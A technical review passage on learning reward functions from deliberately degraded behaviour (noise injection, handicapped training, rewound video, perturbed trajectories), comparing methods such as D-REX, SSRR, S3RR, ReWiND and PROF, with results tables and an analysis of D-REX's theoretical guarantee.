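where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_\eta$ is the same policy with noise. Without the fraction, the discriminator would treat the random actions as if the policy had chosen them. The fraction is an *importance weight*, which counts an action for less if noise made it more common. With four actions, $\pi_\eta(a|s)=(1-\eta)\pi(a|s)+\eta/4$, so at $\eta=0.25$ the weights in one state might be as follows.

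| Action | Probability under the policy | Probability with noise | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.7375 | 1.22 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.0925 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.0925 | 0.43 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.0775 | 0.26 |

Multiplying each weight by the action's probability with noise gives its probability under the noiseless policy. On average, the discriminator therefore weights the actions in each state in the same proportions as the noiseless policy would choose them. The weight cannot exceed $1/(1-\eta)$, or 1.33 here, so no single action can dominate the loss.

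The weights do not correct the distribution of states. Suppose a random torque flips the cheetah onto its back, and it then follows its normal policy for 100 steps. Those steps get weights close to 1, even if the cheetah would never have ended up on its back under the noiseless policy. A full correction would also multiply each weight by $d_\pi(s)/d_{\pi_\eta}(s)$, where $d$ is how often a policy visits a state. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of ratio in cloning to allow for demonstrations that cover states unevenly because of biased collection or incomplete recordings.

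In Noisy-AIRL, a full correction would largely defeat the purpose of the noise, which is to supply unfamiliar states. The expected loss would be the same as in ordinary AIRL and put almost no weight on those states.

Leaving the states uncorrected also changes the reward that AIRL learns. For each state-action pair, the loss is lowest when $D/(1-D)$ equals the demonstrator's frequency of that pair divided by $d_{\pi_\eta}(s)\pi(a|s)$. Since AIRL defines $D/(1-D)$ as $e^{f(s,a)}/\pi(a|s)$, the ideal discriminator has

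$$f(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a|s)+\log\frac{d_E(s)}{d_{\pi_\eta}(s)}$$

where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy and $d_E$ its state frequencies. In ordinary AIRL, the last term disappears once the policy matches the demonstrator. In Noisy-AIRL, it remains. If the cheetah spends 1% of the demonstration on its back and 5% of the noisy runs, every step there carries a penalty of $\log 0.2$, or about −1.6. So the initial reward already treats the states that noise leads to as bad, before SSRR fits any curve. This relies on the same premise as D-REX's ranking.

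Noisy-AIRL reduces the shift but does not remove it. Its training noise stops at 0.25, but SSRR then uses the reward to score runs at 21 noise levels from 0 to 1, so three quarters of that range is above any noise level used in training.

### Correlation with the true reward

Chen and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. They produced noisy runs from a clone, AIRL's policy and Noisy-AIRL's policy, and trained SSRR's and D-REX's rewards on each set. They measured how well each learned reward correlated with the true one on new runs. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five trials.

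| Task | Source of the noisy runs | SSRR | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Clone | 0.883 ± 0.052 | 0.845 ± 0.028 |
| HalfCheetah | AIRL | 0.917 ± 0.017 | 0.895 ± 0.029 |
| HalfCheetah | Noisy-AIRL | 0.941 ± 0.025 | 0.860 ± 0.018 |
| Hopper | Clone | −0.050 ± 0.031 | −0.023 ± 0.129 |
| Hopper | AIRL | 0.813 ± 0.031 | 0.797 ± 0.015 |
| Hopper | Noisy-AIRL | 0.940 ± 0.008 | 0.880 ± 0.017 |
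| Ant | Clone | 0.649 ± 0.071 | 0.621 ± 0.024 |
| Ant | AIRL | 0.615 ± 0.024 | 0.335 ± 0.045 |
| Ant | Noisy-AIRL | 0.970 ± 0.006 | 0.199 ± 0.010 |

D-REX averages 0.48 across the three tasks when it uses the clone's runs, its own kind of data, while SSRR with Noisy-AIRL averages 0.95. The abstract gives a figure of about 0.75 for earlier work, apparently because the introduction lists D-REX's Hopper result as 0.797, which D-REX achieved with AIRL's runs.

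Neither half of the method accounts for the whole improvement. SSRR averages 0.49 on the clone's runs, hardly better than D-REX, while D-REX averages 0.65 on Noisy-AIRL's runs. Most of D-REX's gain comes from Hopper, where neither method learned anything from the clone's runs.

That failure may have to do with a change Chen and colleagues made to the task. A Hopper run normally ends when the robot falls, so the return is almost proportional to the length of the run, and a constant reward of 1 per step would correlate almost perfectly with the true reward. To rule this out, they let Hopper and Ant runs continue after a fall. But a clone that falls early then lies on the ground for most of the run at every noise level, so adding noise can't make its performance much worse.

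The Ant results are the best evidence that Noisy-AIRL helps by improving the initial reward. D-REX uses the noisy runs but not the initial reward. Switching from AIRL to Noisy-AIRL lowered D-REX's correlation from 0.335 to 0.199 but raised SSRR's from 0.615 to 0.970. If Noisy-AIRL helped only by producing better runs, D-REX should have benefited too. However, SSRR's reward takes both the state and the action as input, whereas D-REX's formula uses only the state. SSRR can therefore detect random torques directly, which could account for part of the gap.

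The new runs came from an agent learning the task with the true reward. Chen and colleagues saved the agent every 1,000 training steps and recorded one run each time, so the runs range from incompetent to much better than the demonstrations. This tests extrapolation, but a set this wide can produce a high correlation even if the learned reward doesn't rank the best runs correctly. The set also lacks runs from a policy trained on the learned reward, which matter most for covariate shift because training draws the policy toward the reward's errors.

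### Returns of the final policies

The next table gives the true returns of policies trained on the learned rewards.

| Task | Demonstrations | Average | Best | SSRR | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 1,085 | 1,085 | 2,853 | 1,619 |
| Hopper | 4 | 1,130 | 1,253 | 3,298 | 1,574 |
| Ant | 10 | 1,157 | 1,202 | 3,944 | 2,185 |

Both methods beat the best demonstration on all three tasks. Some figures in the introduction again differ from those in the table. The introduction lists SSRR's improvement over the average Ant demonstration as 141%, but the table's returns give 241%.

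These returns are higher than a user should expect, because Chen and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best of five learned rewards for each task. When Cui and colleagues trained SSRR policies on HalfCheetah without selecting rewards this way, the policies barely beat the demonstrator on average.

Reward correlation also does not reliably predict the final return. If D-REX's Hopper reward came from the clone's runs, its correlation was at most about 0.24, the largest value possible among five numbers with the mean and standard deviation in the table. Yet the policy beat the best demonstration by 26%. The opposite happened in a follow-up study, where Chen and colleagues degraded the behaviour by giving AIRL fewer demonstrations. On Ant, the learned rewards had an average correlation of 0.941, but the policy trained on the best of them earned only 61% of the best demonstration's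 return. The researchers suggest that the correlation was still too low. Covariate shift is another possible explanation, since the policy may have found states that the test runs never visited and where the learned reward was too high.

SSRR also did poorly in an outside comparison. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) tested it and D-REX on mixed demonstrations, which in two simulated tasks ranged from near-optimal to worse than random. The researchers think both methods did poorly because adding noise to failed attempts does not reliably make them worse. Their own method did better, but unlike D-REX and SSRR, it also used correct rankings for 5% of the demonstrations.

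### A robot that plays table tennis

Chen and colleagues also taught a robot arm with seven joints to hit a topspin shot. A machine fed it balls at a fixed speed and angle, and two cameras tracked them. A person moved the arm by hand through five deliberately mediocre strokes. The balls barely cleared the net, travelled slowly and had little spin.

The robot takes joint speeds as commands. The researchers could not simply replace these with random values, so they added smooth random disturbances to the stroke, from none up to eight, and its quality dropped clearly over that range. The rest of the procedure was the same as in simulation. The table compares the five demonstrations with five strokes by AIRL's policy and ten by SSRR's.

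| Measure | Demonstrations | AIRL | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return speed (pixels per second) | 122.76 ± 36.74 | 107.13 ± 1.66 | 161.97 ± 31.19 |
| Downward acceleration (pixels per second²) | 318.99 ± 6.56 | 331.04 ± 27.43 | 363.57 ± 29.37 |
| SSRR's learned reward | 61.83 ± 4.24 | 73.73 ± 2.33 | 86.26 ± 13.45 |

SSRR's shots were 32% faster than the demonstrator's. The researchers measured spin by how sharply the ball dropped, and its downward acceleration was 14% higher. They report 40% more topspin, which would match the 14% figure if spin caused about a third of the downward acceleration in the demonstrations and gravity caused most of the rest. The differences in speed and spin were statistically significant. The learned reward was also higher, but this is weak evidence of improvement because SSRR trained the policy to increase it.

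SSRR's stroke succeeded 75% of the time and AIRL's 20%. The table's averages for SSRR come from ten successful strokes and leave out the quarter that failed. All five demonstrations cleared the net, so whether the robot surpassed its teacher depends on how much a faster shot with more spin is worth compared with a reliable one. The experiment is still a valuable test on real hardware with a human demonstrator, though it did not include D-REX or isolate the effect of Noisy-AIRL.

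### Updating the reward as the policy improves

A method can protect the final reward from covariate shift by continuing to train it on the states the new policy visits. AIRL and Aux-AIRL do this automatically because they train the reward and the policy together.

LEOS-IL, the method of Pan and colleagues, combines this with a reward learned in advance. It first trains a scoring model $f(s,a)$ on recordings from several demonstrators, to estimate the probability that an action came from a good policy. It then alternates between improving the learner and updating the model on the learner's latest runs, for 200 rounds. The learner's reward is $-\log(1-f(s,a))$, and the model's loss is

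$$L(f)=L_{demo}(f)+\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi}\big[-\log(1-f(s,a))\big]+2\,L_{mix}(f)$$

$L_{demo}$ is the original loss on the demonstrations. $L_{mix}$ smooths the scores by blending a highly rated demonstrated action with one of the learner's. A blend that is 70% demonstration should score about 0.7. The middle term is the learner's own average reward, so the model is trained to reduce what the learner is trained to increase. If the learner finds a state where $f$ is wrongly 0.9, it earns 2.3 per step there. Its next runs then contain many such steps, and the update lowers their score, which reduces the reward. At $f=0.3$, for example, each step would earn only 0.36.

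However, the update also lowers the score of good behaviour, because Pan and colleagues treat everything the learner does as suboptimal, even once it has become competent. They acknowledge that the model then has difficulty distinguishing the learner's behaviour from the good demonstrations, much like the discriminator in GAIL. If the learner discovered something better than any demonstration, its reward for that behaviour would fall too.

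The results on Ant are consistent with this. The demonstrations mixed actions from a good policy (return 6,766) and a poor one (return 1,266). LEOS-IL reached a return of 6,085 when half the actions came from the good policy and 5,932 when only a tenth did. Both returns were far above the average demonstration's but below the good policy's.

Updating can also go badly wrong. After each update, the model reselects which demonstrated actions to treat as good, and a stopping rule freezes this selection once it has settled. Without the rule, the model's mistakes built up as the learner improved, and the returns fell to 2,130 and 1,018, the second worse than the poor policy. When Pan and colleagues left out the reselection, the return changed little if half the actions were good, but fell to 3,316 if only a tenth were. These tests show how sensitive the procedure is, but the model kept learning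 from the learner's runs in all of them, so they don't measure how much that updating helps.

D-REX and SSRR could update their rewards without labelling the learner's best behaviour as bad. They could add noise to the new policy, rank its runs by noise level as before, and continue training the reward on them. These runs would cover states near those the policy now visits, and the noiseless ones would rank highest. But each round would depend on noise making the new policy worse. If the policy had already learned to exploit a fault in the reward, noise would disrupt the exploit, and ranking the noisier runs lower would reinforce it.

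## Degrading behaviour by means other than random actions

Random actions are easy to add, but they produce a narrow range of failures. Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a red plate. Random actions will make it drop the cup or miss the plate. A half-trained policy might well place the cup neatly on a blue plate, which random actions will almost never do. If a reward is learned only from drops and misses, nothing in its training data ensures that it gives a low score to choosing the wrong plate.

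Besides making behaviour worse, a method must let researchers know which of two versions is worse without checking. The versions should include the mistakes that a learner is likely to make. The change also mustn't accidentally turn a failure into a success, because the label would then be wrong. Since 2021, researchers have tried weakening the learner, playing recordings backwards and altering the recorded numbers. Most of the recent work no longer tries to surpass a demonstrator and instead uses degraded behaviour to teach a model what failure looks like.

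### Weakening the learner

Chen and colleagues still aimed to surpass the demonstrator. Their 2021 method, Systematic Self-Supervised Reward Regression (S3RR), keeps SSRR's fitted curve and second reward network but replaces the noise with handicapped training. It trains AIRL from scratch several times, each time with a bigger handicap, and records runs of each resulting policy. Chen and colleagues tried three kinds of handicap.

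| Handicap | Settings, mildest first | Assigned degradation level |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer demonstrations | 10, 6, 3, 1 | 0, 0.44, 0.78, 1 |
| Smaller networks | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 layers | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 |
| Sparser weights | penalty λ of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10, 100 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 |

In the last of these, the policy maximises its return minus $\lambda\lVert\phi\rVert_1$, where $\lVert\phi\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. A large $\lambda$ pushes most of the weights to zero.

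The ranking of degraded policies is less certain with these methods than with noise. AIRL runs vary in quality, so a policy trained on three demonstrations may turn out worse than one trained on a single demonstration. Network size is also a questionable scale of degradation. On HalfCheetah, every layer has only four units, while the state has 17 numbers, and adding layers doesn't widen that bottleneck. The clearest failure came from weight sparsity on Ant, where a penalty of 10 produced a policy that acted randomly, but a penalty of 100, supposedly the worst setting, produced one that performed well. SSRR can't represent this pattern because its sigmoid can't both rise and fall.

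The table gives the learned reward's average correlation with the true reward over five trials, and the true return of the final policy. As in the original SSRR study, the researchers trained each policy on the learned reward with the highest correlation.

| Method | HalfCheetah correlation | HalfCheetah return | Ant correlation | Ant return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best demonstration | – | 1,246 | – | 1,559 |
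| S3RR, fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 573 | 0.941 | 956 |
| S3RR, smaller networks | 0.977 | 4,968 | 0.816 | 944 |
| S3RR, sparser weights | 0.996 | 8,022 | 0.741 | 952 |
| SSRR with Noisy-AIRL | 0.941 | 2,853 | 0.970 | 3,944 |

With sparser weights, the HalfCheetah policy earned 644% of the best demonstration's return. Its return of 8,022 was 181% higher than SSRR's 2,853. Chen and colleagues report a 415% improvement, a figure they get by subtracting SSRR's 229% from 644%. Neither figure is a like-for-like comparison, because the SSRR returns come from the earlier study, which used different demonstrations.

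On Ant, all three variants scored below even the average demonstration, which had a return of 1,298. Their returns were within about 12 points of each other, although their correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.94. Ant's standard reward includes 1 point per step for staying in a healthy posture, so a robot that hardly moved would receive nearly 1,000 points in 1,000 steps. All three policies may have learned to stand still.

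Giving AIRL fewer demonstrations failed on HalfCheetah as well as on Ant. The learned reward's correlation on HalfCheetah was almost the same as SSRR's, yet SSRR's policy earned five times as much. Chen and colleagues argue that probably no single kind of degradation suits every task. That seems right, but a user without the true reward then has no way to choose which kind to use, and each degradation level requires another AIRL run.

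### Playing successful recordings backwards

Many of the newer methods are for robot reward models, which take a video and a written instruction and estimate how much of the task the robot has completed. Most available recordings show successes, so a model can do well in training just by predicting more progress in later frames, but it will then reward a policy that fails slowly.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, make failures out of the successes. They cut a successful video of $T$ frames at a random frame $i$ and append some of the preceding frames in reverse order. The training targets are

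$$\text{progress}=\begin{cases}t/T & \text{at forward frame } t\\[2pt](i-t)/T & \text{at the } t\text{-th rewound frame}\end{cases}$$

For a ten-frame video that plays to frame 6 and then rewinds three frames, the progress targets rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. If the robot had just grasped a cup at frame 6, the new ending looks as if it let go. The researchers also pair videos with the wrong instructions and set the target to zero throughout. They mark the position of only the first frame, since a model that received every frame's number could predict progress by counting.

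They tested the model on failed, nearly successful and successful runs of 17 simulated tasks that were not in its training data. The rank correlation between its scores and the correct order was 0.82, compared with 0.56 without rewound video and 0.47 for the best competing model. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of reinforcement learning raised the average success rate on five tasks from 12% to 68%. The robot also received a bonus when a person told it that it had succeeded, so the learned reward was not responsible for the whole gain. But the bonus can't explain the whole gain either, because a competing reward model raised success only from 8% to 10%.

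Rewinding is meant to teach the model to recognise failure. No target is higher than 1, the value at the end of a successful demonstration, so the model never learns to score anything higher than a completed demonstration. Recognising failure can help a policy succeed more often, but it gives little information about how to do the task better than the person in the video.

Later reward models combine rewinding with other sources of failure. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. The model learns to estimate progress from successful runs and to judge which of two videos better completes the task. The worse video may be a rewound success, a recording of a different task or a real failed attempt. Real failures can be used without progress scores, as long as each is paired with a successful run. Every video in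 a comparison has eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue. *RoboReward* (2026) creates partial successes by cutting successful episodes short, and failures by pairing unchanged videos with instructions that the robot did not carry out.

These methods make the order nearly certain, but they produce a limited range of failures. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, point out that a real setback happens forwards in time. A dropped cup falls and may break, whereas in a reversed video of a lift it descends smoothly in the gripper. Swapped instructions also leave out some failures. They teach a model to notice that a video shows a different task, but a robot that puts the right cup on the wrong plate has done most of the right task.

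The same researchers tested 27 models and prompting set-ups on 1,117 videos of real robots, and none tracked lost progress reliably. Robometer detected 26% of the one-second steps in which the robot lost progress, but more than half of the cases in which the robot undid something it had already achieved. Rewound video most resembles these failures, though the real failures in Robometer's training data may also have helped. RoboReward detected only 4% of the steps with lost progress, partly because its five-point scale is too coarse for small changes, but it was good at identifying successful runs once they had finished.

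Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward models, including a version of ReWiND they trained themselves, with human judgments of real robot runs. The models agreed with people on 72–77% of pairs for picking and placing objects, but on only 52–62% for tool use. Guessing would give 50%. They blame the lack of real failures in training. The comparison doesn't show that rewinding in particular is at fault, because the two models that don't use it also did badly.

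They then gave examples of failure to one of those two, a prompted general-purpose model. Written descriptions hardly helped. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding a score for each moment of the failure improved it by about 10% on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the tasks in the test, so a robot might gain less on a new task.

### Random actions with measured progress

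In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) use both random actions and reversed video. In simulation, they interrupt an expert's run with a burst of uniformly random actions, then either end the run or steer the robot back to a later point on the expert's path. They can't re-run a real video with different actions, so they reverse short segments of it.

The simulated runs don't depend on D-REX's premise that noise makes behaviour worse. The simulator knows where everything is, so the researchers can measure progress directly. They combine the gripper's distance from the object with the object's distance from its goal into a single distance $y_t$, and define progress as

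$$v_t=\frac{\max(y)-y_t}{\max(y)-\min(y)}$$

If a random action happens to help, its label goes up. As written, though, the formula scales each run by its own largest and smallest distances. If the combined distance starts at 50 cm and a failed run only reduces it to 30 cm, the moment at 30 cm counts as complete progress. The labels are comparable between runs only if the implementation takes both distances from the expert's run.

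The resulting model describes what has changed in the video and then estimates progress. Schroeder and colleagues used that estimate as the only reward for policies that started from random behaviour. These policies succeeded at least 50% of the time on 24 of 40 tasks, compared with seven tasks when GPT-5, a general-purpose model from 2025, supplied the reward. The tasks had no demonstrations, so there was no demonstrator to surpass. The aim was to recognise progress and failure well enough to train a policy from scratch.

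In one experiment, the researchers removed the simulated failures and kept the reversed videos. Policies then more often earned high predicted progress without doing the task, for example by hovering near the object. This is good evidence that reversal alone covers too few failures. However, the random actions may not explain the whole difference, because the removed runs also had better labels than the reversed videos.

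### Noisy copies as a test for reward programs

In *PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the reward functions and degraded behaviour helps to choose between them. The language model receives a description of the task and writes several candidates as short Python programs. The method then scores each program on one expert trajectory, a set of other recordings and 10,000 noisy copies of the expert's run:

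$$S=\tfrac12\big(\text{share of recordings with } R\le\lambda\;+\;\text{share of noisy copies with } R<\lambda\big)$$

Here $R$ is a trajectory's return under the candidate program, and $\lambda$ is the expert's return plus a tolerance of 1%. The language model compares the highest- and lowest-scoring programs and writes improved versions.

Sun and colleagues make a copy by adding small Gaussian errors to the recorded states and actions. The altered actions are never executed, so unlike D-REX's random torques, they don't affect later steps.

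They leave the last step of each copy alone because it often determines whether the run succeeded. Suppose success means stopping within 0.5 metres of a goal, and the expert stops 0.45 metres away. A small error in the final position could turn this success into a failure. The same error could turn a near miss into a success, and the method would then penalise a program for scoring it correctly.

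The tolerance weakens the test. Consider a program that gives 1 point per step whatever the robot does. If the expert's run lasts 1,000 steps, its return is 1,000 and $\lambda$ is 1,010. Noisy copies of the same length also get 1,000, which is below $\lambda$, so they all count as worse than the expert. The program gets a perfect score unless some recording lasts more than 1,010 steps. PROF therefore relies heavily on the language model to write sensible programs.

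PROF is meant to find a good reward, and it scores a reward highest when nothing beats the expert, but some of its policies did surpass the best demonstration. Sun and colleagues trained them by offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of recordings and no new attempts. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is a reference expert, the best trajectories in three HalfCheetah datasets scored 45.0, 42.4 and 92.8. With one of the two offline algorithms they tried, PROF's policies scored 54.3, 46.2 and 94.8. A competing method that rewards closeness to the expert's recorded steps also beat the best trajectory on all three, with 45.9, 43.0 and 95.7, so noise isn't necessary for this result, and the offline algorithm probably accounts for much of the improvement.

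### Lowering the reward around the demonstrations

Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025), in *SR-Reward*, use noise for the opposite of D-REX's purpose: to keep the learner close to the expert. Their reward is based on how often the expert goes on to visit each feature of the states and actions. A network $M$ learns this discounted count from the demonstrations by solving

$$M(s,a)=\phi(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[M(s',a')\big]$$

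where $\phi(s,a)$ lists the features and $s'$ and $a'$ are the expert's next state and action. The reward is the length of the vector $M(s,a)$, so it is high where the expert spends a lot of time.

To keep the network from giving high rewards to unfamiliar states, Azad and colleagues add Gaussian noise to recorded states and actions. They train the network to give each altered pair a fraction $e^{-d/\sigma^2}$ of the original reward, where $d$ is the distance between the original and altered features and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the reward falls. With $\sigma=0.3$, the value they used for three object-handling tasks, a distance of 0.09 cuts the reward to 37% of the original, and 0.18 cuts it to 14%.

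SR-Reward lowers the reward for every departure from the expert, including those that would improve on the expert's behaviour. This is reasonable if the expert is good and the aim is to match it.

It worked fairly well for that aim. On a scale where 100 is about the expert's level, it scored 71 at stacking cubes and 52 at turning a tap, while a clone scored 51 and 20. The altered pairs helped or made little difference on all three tasks. But they protect the reward only near the demonstrations. The researchers warn that a policy exploring further away could still find rewards that are far too high, so they recommend the method for offline learning.

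### Deliberately worse answers

Developers of language models also make preference data by producing answers that they expect to be worse. In ALMoST (2023), researchers assumed that a large model with many examples in its prompt writes better answers than a small model with few. S3RR uses much the same handicaps. RLCD, from the same year, prompts one model to answer well and then badly, and labels the two answers accordingly. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) has a model answer a slightly different question and uses the result as the worse answer to the original one, much as RoboReward swaps instructions. Training Llama 3 70B on such pairs to recognise poor answers raised its score on RewardBench, a test of judging answers, from 75.4 to 88.3.

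*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to surpassing a demonstrator. The researchers paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, treated the larger model's answers as better, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these preferences. Across 11 benchmarks, the trained model matched Tülu 3, a model built from the same base whose developers relied on much stronger models, such as GPT-4o, for preference data. Geng and colleagues argue that such pairs can improve a model even when training it to imitate the weak answers would make it worse. As in D-REX, the learner benefits from the difference between two poor examples.

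## Mathematical conditions for surpassing the demonstrator

Brown and colleagues proved a sufficient condition for a learner to surpass the demonstrator. The condition applies to any method that learns a reward and then optimises it, whether or not it uses noise. They argue separately that ranking noisy runs makes the learned reward accurate enough to meet the condition.

### D-REX's sufficient condition

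Suppose the learned reward is $\hat R(s)=w^T\phi(s)$, where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The reward error in state $s$ is $\epsilon(s)=R^*(s)-\hat R(s)$. Write $\Phi_\pi=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t)]$ for a policy's discounted feature counts, $\pi^*$ for the best policy under the true reward and $\hat\pi$ for the learned policy. Brown and colleagues prove that $\hat\pi$ beats the demonstrator's average return if

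$$J(\pi^*|R^*)-J(\mathcal{D}|R^*)>\|\Phi_{\pi^*}-\Phi_{\hat\pi}\|_\infty+\frac{2\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

The left-hand side is the demonstrator's average shortfall from the best possible return. The first term on the right is the largest difference between the optimal and learned policies in any one feature count, and $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest reward error in any state.

The proof shows that the right-hand side limits the learner's own shortfall, which splits into three parts:

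$$J(\pi^*|R^*)-J(\hat\pi|R^*)=w^T(\Phi_{\pi^*}-\Phi_{\hat\pi})+\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\epsilon(s_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\epsilon(s_t)\Big]$$

Because the weights add up to at most 1, the first part cannot exceed the largest feature gap. Each expectation lies within $\|\epsilon\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$ of zero, since $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$, so the two differ by at most $2\|\epsilon\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$. If the demonstrator falls short by more than the sum of these two bounds, the learner must have the higher return. The same proof applies to the best demonstration if its return replaces the average return.

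With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, returns are at most 100. A reward error of 0.01 per step can then reduce the return by up to 2 units, and an error of 0.1 can reduce it by up to 20. The table gives the largest error the condition allows if the optimal return is 100 and there is no feature gap.

| Demonstrator's return | Shortfall | Reward error must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0.05 |
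| 60 | 40 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.40 |

For a given reward error, a worse demonstrator is easier to beat. But in D-REX, a very poor demonstrator probably increases that error, because adding noise barely worsens a clone that is already close to random. The method works best with a demonstrator that performs well above random but well below the optimum.

The theorem does not require near-optimal behaviour in the data, although *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) describes T-REX, D-REX and SSRR as assuming it. D-REX's HalfCheetah policy achieved five times the return of the single demonstration it started from. The paper also lists the assumption that the demonstrator and learner share the same set of actions. D-REX's cloning step needs this, but Brown and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't, because it involves only the states that each policy visits.

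### How much the condition assumes

Nobody can check the condition on a real task, because the shortfall and the reward error both depend on the true reward. A high reward correlation doesn't show that the condition holds, because researchers calculate it from whole trajectories, in which errors can cancel out, while $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error in any state, including states that no recorded run visited.

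The feature gap is the least satisfactory term. If the true reward is close to linear in the features, a policy with nearly the same feature counts as the optimal one is nearly optimal, so requiring a small gap comes close to assuming the result. The gap can also be large because of features that don't affect the reward. Suppose the learned cheetah runs as well as the optimal one but has a discounted count of head bobs that is 30 higher. The right-hand side of the condition goes up by 30, even though neither the true reward nor the learned one gives head bobs any weight.

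In fact, the proof can do without the term. If reinforcement learning finds the best policy for $\hat R$, then $w^T\Phi_{\hat\pi}$ is at least as large as $w^T\Phi_{\pi^*}$, and the first part of the learner's shortfall is zero or negative. If it finds a policy whose learned return is within $\delta$ of the best, that part is at most $\delta$. The condition becomes

$$J(\pi^*|R^*)-J(\mathcal{D}|R^*)>\delta+\frac{2\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

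This version doesn't need a linear reward either. What it does need is a small reward error.

Both versions are sufficient but not necessary. If the learned reward is 0.5 too low in every state, the error term is 100 and the guarantee is lost. But when all runs have the same length, a constant error lowers every return equally and doesn't change which policy is best. In an intermediate line of their proof, Brown and colleagues use the largest error minus the smallest, which is zero here, but they then replace it with the looser $2\|\epsilon\|_\infty$. Errors in states that neither policy reaches are also harmless, though they count towards the maximum.

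### How rankings narrow the possible rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning can leave the reward very uncertain even when the demonstrator is optimal. Suppose a robot chooses between three doors with true rewards of 10, 9 and −100, and the demonstrator always picks the first. Rewards of 1, 0 and 0 are fully consistent with that choice. But if someone then locks the first door, a robot that learned those rewards has no reason to prefer the second door to the third. Brown and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that a ranking can contain information that optimal behaviour lacks.

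For a linear reward, a correct pair in which $\tau_j$ is better than $\tau_i$ gives the constraint

$$w^T(\Phi_{\tau_j}-\Phi_{\tau_i})>0$$

Geometrically, the constraint places the true weights on one side of a plane through the origin. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) also describes a comparison as cutting the space of possible rewards in half. Brown and colleagues define reward ambiguity as the volume of weights that satisfy every constraint. They prove that a ranking of all policies leaves no more ambiguity than knowing the optimal one, because the ranking includes every comparison with the optimal policy as well as comparisons among the other policies. D-REX never has such a ranking because its runs range only from the clone's behaviour to random behaviour.

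They also estimate how quickly random correct pairs reduce the ambiguity. If each pair removes half of the wrong weights that are left, then removing $x$% of them takes

$$k=\log_2\frac{1}{1-x/100}$$

pairs. For 99% this gives 6.6, so seven pairs are enough.

Nearly correct weights are harder to rule out than the halving assumption implies, because they disagree with the true weights on very few pairs. With two features, the weights can be drawn as an arrow, and an arrow $\theta$ degrees from the true one violates a fraction $\theta/180$ of randomly oriented constraints. An arrow 10 degrees off therefore has a 67% chance of surviving seven random pairs. Averaged over all directions, $k$ random pairs leave a fraction $1/(k+1)$ of the possible arrows, so seven pairs leave 12.5% and reaching 1% takes 99 pairs.

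With many features, it is more accurate to treat each of the first few pairs as halving the set of possible weights, because most wrong directions are nearly perpendicular to the true one. But the volume of the remaining set is then a poor measure of accuracy. With 100 features, the directions within about 77 degrees of the true one make up only 1% of all directions. Seven random pairs could therefore remove 99% of the possible weights and still leave many that barely resemble the true ones, while the theorem requires the error to be small in every state.

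### Why noisy pairs can all give the same constraint

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that sampling random constraints on the true reward is infeasible, and propose noise as a practical way to produce a wide variety of ranked runs. The runs narrow down the possible rewards more if their feature counts differ in many directions, but they may all differ in only one.

Suppose the average feature counts move in a straight line from the clone's, $\Phi_0$, to those of random behaviour, $\Phi_1$:

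$$\Phi(\eta)=\big(1-g(\eta)\big)\Phi_0+g(\eta)\Phi_1$$

where $g$ rises from 0 to 1 with the noise level. For any two levels $\eta_j<\eta_i$,

$$\Phi(\eta_j)-\Phi(\eta_i)=\big(g(\eta_i)-g(\eta_j)\big)(\Phi_0-\Phi_1)$$

The first factor on the right is positive, so every pair gives the same constraint, $w^T(\Phi_0-\Phi_1)>0$, however many levels there are.

The invented cheetah runs used earlier to explain D-REX fit this case exactly. Leaving out head bobs, they had 10 strides and 2 stumbles without noise, 6 and 5 at $\eta=0.5$, and 2 and 8 at $\eta=1$. The differences are (4, −3), (4, −3) and (8, −6), so all three pairs require $4w_1-3w_2>0$, which leaves half of all directions. Twenty noise levels on the same line would give 190 pairs and still leave half, whereas 190 random pairs would leave about 0.5%. These three sets of weights all produce the correct ranking:

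| Weight on strides | Weight on stumbles | Learned returns at η = 0, 0.5 and 1 | What the reward favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −3 | 34, 9, −16 | Striding without stumbling |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 11, 10 | Striding and stumbling |
| −1 | −2 | −14, −16, −18 | Standing still |

More runs would not rule out the last two. Training tends towards the first, and the intermediate noise levels don't change this, because (4, −3) is the direction of the clone's counts minus the random policy's. The ranking still leaves a large set of possible rewards, so if D-REX succeeds in such a task, it is because training picks a good one from that set.

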